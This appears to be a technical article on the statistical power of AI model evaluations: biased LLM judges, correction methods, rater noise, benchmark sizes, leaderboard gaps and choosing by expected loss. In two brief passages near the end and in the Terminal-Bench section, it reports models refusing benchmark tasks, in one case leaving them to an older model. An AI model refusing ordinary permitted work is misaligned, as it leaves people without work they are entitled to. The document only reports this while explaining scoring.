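Suppose generators A and B both succeed 50% of the time. The judge rejects 85% of inadequate outputs from either generator, but it passes 87% of A's adequate outputs and only 85% of B's. It will then pass 51% of A's outputs and 50% of B's. Because half of each generator's outputs are adequate, the two-point difference in how often the judge passes adequate outputs creates a one-point gap between equally good generators.

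More ratings make this error more likely to be mistaken for a real difference. The chance of finding a statistically significant difference rises from about 7% with 1,000 outputs per generator to 80% with 39,200, just as it does for a real one-point gap, because the test cannot distinguish the two.

The same kind of bias can hide a real difference. Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 49%. A judge that is 85% accurate will pass both equally often if it passes B's adequate outputs at a rate 1.4 percentage points higher than A's.

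Arawjo cites evidence that language models used as judges favour longer answers, confident answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. A judge with any of these biases could easily favour one generator over the other by two points.

Checking for such a bias requires many human ratings. To detect a difference between 87% and 85% with 80% power, the evaluator needs about 4,700 outputs from each generator that humans have rated adequate. At a 50% success rate, humans have to rate about 9,400 outputs from each generator to find that many.

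High agreement between a judge and human raters is no substitute for this check. In simulations, Arawjo found that running ordinary tests on a judge's scores produced too many false positives. For pass/fail ratings, higher agreement reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For scores on a five-point scale, however, false positives were most frequent when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random noise gives narrow intervals, so even a small bias becomes significant.

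### When a biased metric beats a small human study

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, argue that a biased metric can still be preferable to a small human study for deciding which of two systems is better. The human study can pick the wrong system by chance. A metric can score many outputs at almost no cost, so chance has little effect on its result, and its bias may be too small to reverse the order of the systems.

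Wei and Jia tested this on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019. People had scored the translations from 0 to 100, with roughly 1,300 to 5,600 judgments per system. Wei and Jia treated the average score that unlimited human judgments would give as the true score, then resampled the data many times to see how often each method chose the wrong system.

The full human evaluation was wrong about 4.7% of the time. BERTScore, a metric that uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, would be wrong on 8.6% of pairs of systems even with an unlimited test set. But human evaluation makes more errors as the number of judgments falls, and its error rate matches BERTScore's at about 600 judgments per system. With only 300 judgments per system, BERTScore would be more accurate on average.

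This fits the arithmetic of bias. A human study with 1,000 error-free ratings per generator picks the better of two generators 67% of the time when their success rates differ by one percentage point. A judge that rates unlimited outputs is right equally often if its bias varies across pairs of generators with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is the standard error of the gap in the human study.

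A human study and an automatic judge are not equally good as evidence. A human study's interval shows how uncertain its result is, and rating more outputs narrows it. Scoring more outputs with the judge also narrows the interval, but around the wrong value, because the judge's bias stays the same. Wei and Jia count it as an advantage that BERTScore found significant differences in more than half of the pairs where human ratings did not. But a significant difference in BERTScore shows only that the systems' scores differ, and their translations may be equally good.

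The figure of 600 judgments is also an average over many pairs of systems, including some far apart in quality, and it depends on the task. Among 17 summarization systems, the best of the five metrics ranked the worse system higher in about 29% of pairs, even with unlimited data. Anyone using a metric to separate close systems therefore needs evidence that it ranks close systems of that kind correctly.

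Wei and Jia agree that small gaps are hard to detect with human ratings. They calculate that detecting a one-point difference on the 0-to-100 scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from annotators who add no noise. At the 95% power they used, telling 50% from 49% takes about 65,000 pass/fail ratings per generator. Scores on the scale need fewer judgments because they vary less than passes and failures do.

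### Correcting an automated judge

Prediction-powered inference, the method behind Arawjo's corrections, combines human and automated ratings. The automated judge rates all the outputs, and people rate a random sample of them. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on all outputs and adds the difference between the human pass rate and the judge's pass rate on the sample (human minus judge). For example, if the judge passes 52% of all 10,000 outputs and 51% of the sample, and people pass 47% of the sample, the corrected rate is 48%.

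If the evaluator does this separately for each generator, a judge's leniency towards one of them causes no bias, because it shows up in that generator's sample. The correction adds its own sampling error. A refinement gives the judge's ratings less weight when they correlate poorly with the human ones, so a bad judge does little harm.

Arawjo applied this method to nine common significance tests in the evalstats software, released with the paper in September 2026. Across 2,046 simulated scenarios per test with no real difference, the corrected tests kept their false-positive rates close to 5%, even when several judge biases were combined. In one demonstration with a real judge, ordinary tests gave a highly significant but false result, although the judge's agreement with people counted as "substantial".

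Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. For a generator with a success rate near 50% and a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures, those limits correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%. The 70% accurate judge in the calculations above falls below both.

At a squared correlation of 0.4, the automated ratings make each human rating as informative as about 1.5 human ratings alone. Telling 50% from 49% would then take about 26,000 human ratings per generator instead of 39,200. The software accepts as few as 15 human ratings, which is the minimum for valid statistics but far too few to detect a small gap. The human ratings must come from a random sample. If people rate only the outputs that look doubtful, the correction will be wrong.

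Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take a different approach to a related problem. They test whether one model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, such as 25%, and don't compare two models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the judge's two error rates from a small set of human ratings.
2. Convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which the judge reports failures.
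3. Tighten that limit to allow for sampling error in the judge's ratings and in both estimated error rates.

Feng and colleagues prove that this keeps the risk of approving an unsafe model near the chosen level, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They also derive how accurate the judge must be for the procedure to have more power than a test on the human ratings alone. For a failure rate and a limit both near 50%, their condition implies that the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time on both failing and passing outputs; with a less accurate judge, the evaluator would do better to use only the human ratings.

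Prediction-powered inference has no such threshold in large samples, because it also uses the human ratings as direct evidence about the generator. In the experiments, it usually had more power than the new procedure, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their procedure explicitly estimates the judge's errors, which helps in choosing a judge. Both methods did worse than a test that was given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap", and it has the same cause as the floor in the calculations of von Däniken and colleagues.

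Choosing a different judge, or wording its instructions differently, would also have changed the ratings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much. When three judges rated 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all sources of variation.

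Rating more items doesn't reduce the error that comes from relying on one judge and one version of the instructions. Messing used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and had three judges rate them with five versions of the instructions. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. With 100 matches, a 95% interval from a single judge and a single version contained that value about as often as it should. With 2,000 matches, the interval contained it only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that one judge and version.

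Ratings are more reliable when averaged over several judges and versions of the instructions. For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three of each would halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. In Chatbot Arena, averaging raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% for judges that scored answers on a five-point scale. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. Messing's intervals account for disagreement among judges, but detecting a shared bias still requires human ratings or known correct answers.

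### When human raters disagree

Human raters make mistakes too, and von Däniken and colleagues list their assumption of perfect human ratings as a limitation. The formula for the visible gap applies to people as well as to software. If raters are right 95% of the time, a one-point gap requires 48,400 ratings per generator instead of 39,200. In Wei and Jia's translation data, BERTScore was as accurate as 600 real judgments per system, or 300 from a hypothetical annotator who scores every output correctly, so rater noise roughly doubled the number of judgments needed to match it.

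Having several people rate each output reduces the noise, but it is usually an inefficient use of their time. If each rater is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, the majority of three raters is right 97.2% of the time. Detecting a one-point gap then takes 44,000 outputs per generator, or 132,000 ratings. With one rater per output, it takes 61,300 outputs per generator and therefore only 61,300 ratings. Using three raters per output makes sense when outputs are scarce or expensive, or when the evaluator wants to measure how much raters disagree.

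Raters can also disagree because they apply different standards. Wei and Jia note that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently, and that in one WMT competition, asking about grammar gave a different ranking from asking about meaning. Collecting more ratings won't settle such a disagreement, because the ratings measure different things. The same people should also rate both generators, because if A's raters are slightly less strict than B's, A will appear better.

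Even careful human evaluations can be wrong about systems of similar quality. In the 2020 WMT competition, the first round of human ratings contradicted most metrics about one pair of translation systems, but a second round agreed with the metrics.

### Memory, time limits and other test conditions

Coding agents usually don't need a judge of this kind, because software can test whether their code works. But an agent's run can also fail because the machine runs out of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the setups with the least and the most computing resources (p < 0.01).

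Anthropic tried six configurations, according to a summary by ZenML, a software company. At first, about 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented such failures. Further increases helped agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed.

Random crashes shrink the measured gap between two agents, as a judge's mistakes do. If 6% of runs crash whatever the agent does, a one-point gap shrinks to 0.94 points, and detecting it takes about 44,200 runs per agent instead of 39,200. If one agent's runs crash more often, the comparison is biased. At a 50% success rate, a crash rate two points higher lowers an agent's measured success rate by one point.

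Extra resources that help agents solve tasks change the success rate itself. An agent that installs large software packages may do well with plenty of memory and badly with little, while one that uses less memory does equally well with either amount. Which agent is better then depends on the machine, so an evaluator has to say which machine the result applies to.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026). Matching removes the unfair advantage that differing configurations can give, but the result may still depend on which configuration is used.

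Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and the remaining errors are mostly model refusals and outputs that exceed the length limit. The maintainers also rerun the whole evaluation whenever an agent's resources change, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

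The harness, or scaffold, is another condition that can differ between agents. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) tested two models with three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Changing a model's harness moved its success rate by 0 to 8 points. Only the largest difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and even that is weak evidence. If each agent attempted each task once, 8 points is a net difference of four tasks, and the lowest p-value McNemar's test can give for that difference is 0.125.

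Messing had more data: 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Some models do better with one harness and some with another, and Messing estimated the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points. When two models are tested with a single harness, this effect adds an error of about 5 points to the gap between them, and adding tasks would not reduce it. To show with 80% power that one model is a point better across harnesses in general, an evaluator would have to average over about 190 harnesses. Someone who will use only one harness can avoid this error by testing both models with it.

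## What gaps can the evaluation sets in use detect?

None of the evaluation sets in the table below can reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 49% one if each generator answers every item once. Near 50%, the smallest detectable gap falls from about 16 points to about 4 as sets grow from 80 to 1,100 items. For MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, it is about 1.3 points.

### From set size to detectable gap

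These figures assume a paired comparison with a variance of p(1 − p), which Wang found to be typical for two language models with similar scores. With n items, the smallest detectable gap is then

gap = 2.80 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

or about 1.4/√n near 50%.

Several of the sets are recent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 80 tasks for AA-AnalystAgent, where agents write and run Python code to reach an answer, and 1,117 for EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, where they operate simulated business software. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists 1,000 prompts for SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 160 bookkeeping tasks. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) uses 322 customer messages in 12 languages, which a system must send to the right department.

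| Evaluation set | Items | Smallest detectable gap near 50% | Near 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AnalystAgent | 80 | 15.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| APEX-Accounting | 160 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| PolyRoute | 322 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
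| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | 1,117 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With 500 tasks, an evaluator has about a 7% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 49%. With the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, the chance is 59%.

Many evaluators run small sets several times, which lets them detect smaller gaps. According to Epoch AI, 8 to 32 runs are usual for benchmarks like GPQA Diamond. On that benchmark, 16 runs lower the smallest detectable gap from 10 points to 5 if the choice of questions accounts for a fifth of the variance, and to 2.5 if it accounts for none.

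Repeating tasks doesn't always add precision. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 80 AA-AnalystAgent tasks five times, but gives a model credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed. This produces 80 scores of 0 or 1, the same number as a single attempt per task would. The result also isn't the success rate of a single attempt, since a model that succeeds 87% of the time on every task would score only about 50%.

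Repeated attempts at the same tasks can also make a set look larger than it is. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 267 tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, exactly a third as many, so the 267 presumably includes three attempts at each task. Putting 267 into the formula gives a detectable gap of 8.6 points instead of 14.8, but the smaller figure is right only if the choice of tasks adds nothing to the variance.

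### When most outputs succeed

At a success rate of 90%, the smallest detectable gap is 0.6 times as large as at 50%, and at 95% it is 0.44 times as large. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the smallest detectable gap at 95% is 2.7 points. A model at 95% has only five points left to gain, so a rival has to fail less than half as often for the benchmark to reliably detect the improvement.

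A table in R&D World (2026) lists two leading models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, at 95.5% and 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the half-point gap amounts to two or three tasks. By the p(1 − p) rule, detecting a true gap of that size would take about 14,200 tasks with one attempt each.

Fable's safeguards are a better reason than the scores to believe that it ranks below Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, describes the two as configurations of one model with different safeguards, and says the same of earlier models in the class. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores to its safeguards, which pass some requests to a weaker model.

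PolyRoute provides a check on the p(1 − p) rule at high success rates. Its five best fine-tuned systems have an average success rate of 95%, for which the rule predicts that two of them will disagree on 4.8% of messages. On average, pairs actually disagreed on 3.6%. From that figure, Khan and K S calculate that, with a 1% false-positive rate, their benchmark can detect gaps of at least 3.6 points among these systems. The largest gap between any two is 2.8 points. At the usual 5% rate, the limit would be 3.0 points, which is still larger than that gap.

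Khan and K S publish this limit with the leaderboard, so readers can see that the order at the top is uncertain. They also decline to rank systems by language. Each language has about 26 messages, and if two systems disagree on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be at least 34 points to be detectable.

The same caution applies to scores for parts of a benchmark. In APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 points on variance analysis, which has 28 tasks. The open set of GDPval, a test of professional work, has 220 tasks, five of them for accountants and auditors. A paired test on five tasks can't find a significant difference, because even if one model wins all five, the p-value is 0.06.

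### Test sets and human ratings in earlier research

Small sets were already a problem before language models became chatbots. In 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* compared the improvements that researchers claimed on popular benchmarks with the smallest gaps those benchmarks could detect:

| Benchmark | Items | Smallest detectable gap | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
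| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The best models had success rates between 91% and 97% on these sets, so a set of fewer than 2,000 items could detect a gap of one or two points. A benchmark can be large enough to detect gaps well below one point, as QQP is, at least when each item already has a correct label and a program can do the scoring. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. By the paper's estimate, only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power.

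The same paper surveyed human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. The survey covered 117 comparisons from 41 papers, all with ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments and more than 200 in only 18%. If these had been pass/fail ratings near 50%, 100 shared items would have been enough to detect a gap of 14 percentage points.

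The paper simulated such studies, with realistic variation between raters and between items, to find out what they could detect. The most common design used 100 items with three raters each. At a typical level of variation, it had enough power to detect a difference between generators only if that difference was at least a fifth of the scale. With less variation, it still had too little power to detect a difference of a twentieth of the scale, which would have taken ten or more ratings per item.

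The survey also found that a third of the experiments didn't say how many ratings each item received, so readers couldn't calculate the statistical power. These figures describe papers from 2019, and later studies may be larger.

### Preference judgments

In many human evaluations, raters choose the better of two outputs rather than judge whether each is adequate. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculates how many of these choices a comparison needs. Lee leaves out ties and defines the preference margin as the probability that a rater prefers one generator's output, minus one half. If raters prefer generator A's output 56% of the time, the margin is six percentage points.

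Each judgment is then like the flip of a nearly fair coin, with a variance of about 1/4. For 90% power at a 5% false-positive rate, this gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63 / margin²

A ten-point margin takes 263 judgments, and a one-point margin takes about 26,300. At 80% power, the one-point margin takes about 19,600.

A one-point preference margin is not the same thing as a one-point gap in success rates. Suppose that raters always prefer an adequate output to an inadequate one and call every other pair a tie. For success rates of 50% and 49%, the margin then depends on the disagreement rate:

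| Disagreement rate | A preferred, ties left out | Preference margin | Judgments without ties, 90% power | Inputs needed to get them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1 point | 26,300 | 52,500 |
| 10% | 55% | 5 points | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| 5% | 60% | 10 points | 263 | 5,250 |

In this simple case, the margin is the gap divided by twice the disagreement rate. The last column matches the paired formula at 90% power because McNemar's test also excludes the inputs on which the generators agree. Detecting a ten-point margin takes only 263 judgments, but raters would have to look at 5,250 pairs of outputs to produce them.

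Real raters also have preferences between two adequate outputs. If A writes more clearly, they might choose its answers 70% of the time, a margin of 20 points over an even split, even though both generators succeed equally often. To measure how often a generator succeeds, an evaluator therefore has to ask raters whether each output is adequate.

Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes (not counting ties), six (17.6%) had margins of ten points or less. The median margin among these six was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Margins of ten points or less occurred in 14% of image comparisons and 41% of code comparisons.

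The 17.6% is a rough estimate. It comes from six pairs out of 34, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 34%, and many of the pairs share a model, which adds more uncertainty. The pairs also aren't typical of all comparisons. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, and the median margin among the 34 was 32 points. Developers who compare two versions of the same model will see near-ties far more often.

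Choosing the prompts cleverly may not help much. Lee proves that if raters' preferences are about equally informative for all kinds of prompts, no way of distributing the judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency. Running a short screening round and then concentrating on the most informative prompts helps only if a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference, which was usually not the case in the Arena data.

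Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences easier to detect, and gives MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks, as an example. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than in the Arena. But the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench, at 28.5 points compared with 32.1 in the Arena, and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were within ten points. These margins don't support the argument, but they don't refute it either, because the two medians come from different sets of pairs.

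Lee recommends planning a study by running a trial of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the measured margin into the formula. In one example, raters prefer a model in 56% of 50 judgments, so the study needs about 730 judgments. But 50 judgments are too few to plan from, since the 95% interval for that preference runs from 42% to 70%.

### An audit of two leaderboards

Kotawala examined how many of the gaps on public leaderboards are large enough for their benchmarks to detect. He calls a pair of models unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than needed to detect a true gap of the displayed size with 80% power. To count as resolved, a displayed gap must therefore be at least the 2.80 standard errors given earlier, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005.

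The first leaderboard was version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Kotawala compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, which gives 40 pairs, and 11 of them were unresolved. The size of the gap mattered most:

| Displayed gap | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, the borderline case from earlier, were one of the seven closest pairs, at 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag. The p-value of 0.049 implies that the models disagreed on about 5.5% of the 10,042 questions, so the smallest detectable gap for this pair was about 0.65 points. That is well below the 1.4 points in the table of benchmarks, which assumes success rates of 50% and a disagreement rate of 25%.

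The second leaderboard ranks models on MMLU-Pro. Among the top ten, four of the nine adjacent pairs were unresolved, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.86 points. But another pair, 0.91 points apart, was resolved. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.90, so the comparison needed about 4,600 questions. The pair with the 0.86-point gap had a correlation of 0.75 and needed about 13,100 questions, slightly more than the benchmark has.

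When Kotawala grouped the questions by their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. One of the two additional pairs was 6.61 points apart and needed only 432 questions without grouping. But its gap came mostly from particular subjects, and with an average of 859 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.036 within subjects raised the requirement to 13,621. The other pair, 1.88 points apart, needed 39,009. Kotawala writes in the introduction that both pairs need more than three times as many questions as the benchmark has, but the results for each pair support this only for the 1.88-point pair.

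Grouping by subject treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of all subjects, which suits a claim that one model is better at academic questions in general. Someone who cares only about these 14 subjects, in these proportions, can use the lower count.

Comparing many pairs of models on one leaderboard also calls for a stricter test. Correcting for the number of pairs raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14 on the Open LLM Leaderboard but kept it at 4 on MMLU-Pro. A test that stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results as they come in left 14 pairs unresolved on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 5 on MMLU-Pro.

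These counts are somewhat uncertain because each requirement depends on the measured gap. When Kotawala redrew the questions at random, four of the seven closest pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard almost always stayed unresolved, while the other three were resolved in some draws but not in others. Kotawala also contrasts the paired results with Miller's sample-size formula, wrongly describing it as unpaired. The formula uses the variance of the paired difference.

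### Where 160 tasks were enough

APEX-Accounting has fewer tasks than HumanEval, yet it separates nearly all the models on its leaderboard. Benchek and colleagues tested nine models and found significant gaps in 34 of the 36 pairs, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

The two exceptions were the smallest gaps. Muse Spark 1.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points (interval −2.9 to 5.1), and GLM-5.2 led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points (interval −1.6 to 5.4). Three other gaps, of 3.7 or 3.8 points, were barely significant.

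Most of the gaps were large. The best model scored 56.4% and the worst 24.4%, and the median gap between two models was 10.7 points. Gaps of that size would often be detectable with 160 pass/fail scores too.

The tasks were also scored with partial credit. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, 13.7 on average, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets, averaged over three attempts. A model that meets seven of 14 criteria gets 50% for the task, while a pass/fail score would be 0 or 100%. Partial-credit scores therefore stay closer to their average. For Claude Fable 5, the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 24 points from task to task, while for pass/fail scores with the same average it would be about 50.

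The intervals for the two closest pairs imply a smallest detectable gap of between 5.0 and 5.7 points, about half the smallest gap that 160 pass/fail scores near 50% could detect. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many tasks, so detecting a one-point gap would take about 4,000 to 5,200 tasks with graded scores, compared with 19,600 with pass/fail scores.

However, the share of criteria met differs from the success rate. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria but completed only 9.5% of the tasks without any error, with an interval from 6.0% to 13.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8.4% and Muse Spark 1.1 completed 7.7%, the reverse of their order by criteria met, and all three intervals overlap widely. A firm that wants to know how often it can use an agent's work without corrections needs these pass/fail scores, but 160 tasks are too few to separate the best models on them.

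Some of the 34 significant gaps are also less certain than they look. The tasks come from ten imaginary companies, with 16 tasks each, but Benchek and colleagues calculated the leaderboard's intervals by resampling individual tasks. If the differences between two models had a correlation of just 0.05 within companies, the standard error would be about a third larger, and the gaps of 3.7 and 3.8 points would probably no longer be significant.

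The choice of tasks could also have favoured some models. The researchers kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of these three are on the leaderboard, and this selection probably lowered their scores relative to the other models.

The automated judge may have inflated GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It agreed with the majority of three experts about 97% of the time, but its precision and recall imply that it credited GPT-5.6 Sol with about 5% more criteria than the experts did, and Claude Fable 5 with almost exactly as many as they did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the excess amounts to about two points, more than half of its 3.7-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody checked the judge on Opus 4.8's answers, so the net effect on this lead is unknown.

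### What developers and evaluators report

Developers take some steps to limit the effect of chance on their results. Google averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance, according to its May 2026 *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic averaged five trials for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied.

Both companies take most or all of their rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications. A reader who has only the two percentages can't do a paired test, even if both models attempted the same tasks. For success rates near 50%, treating the results as independent raises the smallest detectable gap on SWE-bench Verified from 6.3 to 8.9 points.

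Published scores may also come from different test conditions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on those 477 could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, a range wider than many leads.

A score is much more informative when the number of tasks is reported with it. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one attempt per task, this 6.9-point lead would typically be significant with about 170 tasks. An evaluator planning to detect a true gap of that size would need about 350 tasks.

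Some independent evaluators print a margin next to each score, which makes such cases easier to judge. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the leader 65.5% ± 6.2 on a software engineering test and the runner-up 45.3% ± 6.3. If these are 95% margins and the results are independent, the margin on the gap is about ±9 points, so the lead is clear. The next three models, with 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, are effectively tied.

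However, a margin of this kind covers only chance. Vals AI also reports margins, but its score for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 depends on the scoring rule. The model refused some tasks, which an older model then took over. Fable 5.1 scores 85.02% if those tasks count normally and 79.03% if they all count as failures.

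## What should one decide or report when the gap is too small to detect?

An evaluator choosing between two generators that cost the same should take the one with the higher measured rate, even if the lead is far from significant. The evaluator has to pick one, and if the two are close, picking the worse one lowers the success rate only slightly. Claiming that the chosen generator is better requires much stronger evidence.

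### Choosing by expected loss

Suppose A's success rate is one point higher than B's, and an evaluator rates 1,000 outputs from each. B will score higher about 33% of the time. Picking B loses one point, so always picking the higher scorer loses about 0.33 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

For any true gap, the expected loss is the gap times the chance of picking the worse generator:

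expected loss = gap × Φ(−gap / SE)

A larger true gap makes picking the worse generator more harmful but less likely. The expected loss is the gap multiplied by the probability of picking the worse generator. It is largest when the true gap is 0.75 standard errors, where it equals 0.17 standard errors. With 1,000 outputs per generator, the standard error is 2.24 percentage points, so the expected loss is at most 0.38 points. This maximum occurs at a true gap of 1.7 points, when the evaluator picks the worse generator 23% of the time.

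| Rated outputs per generator | Expected loss if the true gap is one point | Worst case over all true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 points | 1.20 points |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 39,200 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

Manski and Tetenov propose choosing the size of medical trials this way in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015). The planner sets a limit on the worst-case loss ("maximum regret") and enrols enough patients to stay below it. For a limit of one percentage point, 145 patients per treatment are enough if doctors then adopt the treatment with the higher success rate. If doctors instead keep the old treatment unless the new one is significantly better in a one-sided 5% test, the trial needs 3,488 patients per treatment.

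The test does so badly because it favors the old treatment. It rarely leads to adopting a worse treatment but often leads to rejecting a better one, and both mistakes harm patients equally. Power calculations are also based on only one gap size. With this one-sided test, a study needs about 30,900 outputs per generator for 80% power to detect a one-point gap. Its worst-case loss is still 0.34 points, which occurs when the new generator is about 0.6 points better and the test often fails to detect the improvement. Picking the higher scorer achieves the same worst-case loss with about 1,300 outputs per generator.

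A follow-up, *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019), applies the method to a melanoma trial with about 970 patients per group. The investigators planned for 83% power to detect a five-point difference in survival, so they accepted a 17% chance of losing five points, or an expected loss of 0.85 points. The paper calculates that 244 patients per group would have kept the worst-case expected loss below 0.85 points, even allowing for the side effects of surgery.

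A two-sided test with 80% power to detect a one-point gap has a 20% chance of missing it, which is an expected loss of 0.2 points. That test needs 39,200 outputs per generator. Simply picking the higher scorer keeps the expected loss within 0.2 points with about 3,600.

### Objections to expected loss

An average loss doesn't show how much the loss varies. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, give the example of a treatment that succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times. Choosing the option with the better record means treating everyone, but if one success had been a failure, it would mean treating no one. They propose penalizing large losses more heavily, which leads to treating only part of the population. In the example, 54% would get the treatment, or 46% with that one outcome changed.

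By their formula, an evaluator who counts 500 adequate outputs from A and 490 from B would send about three quarters of users to A. Splitting users between the generators makes the loss less variable but raises its average. In one of their simulations, the standard deviation of the loss fell from 0.37 to 0.27, while the average rose from 0.16 to 0.21. A company would also have to maintain two generators. For most close pairs, splitting seems a poor choice, since picking the worse generator does so little harm.

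Another objection is that the worst case may be implausible. Someone with good data on earlier comparisons can average the loss over likely gaps instead. *Trial Size* calls this Bayesian approach a coherent alternative, but warns that people often disagree about the prior. The paper also limits its argument to choices between treatments already in use, because trials for drug approval involve legal rules and companies with an interest in the result.

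### When a higher score is not enough

If switching is expensive, the new generator's improvement has to be worth more than the cost of switching. Under the earlier prior, in which gaps are typically around a point, if the measured lead is one point on 1,000 outputs per generator, the best estimate of the true lead is 0.17 points. If switching costs as much as a half-point gain in success rate is worth, the measured lead has to be at least three points to justify switching.

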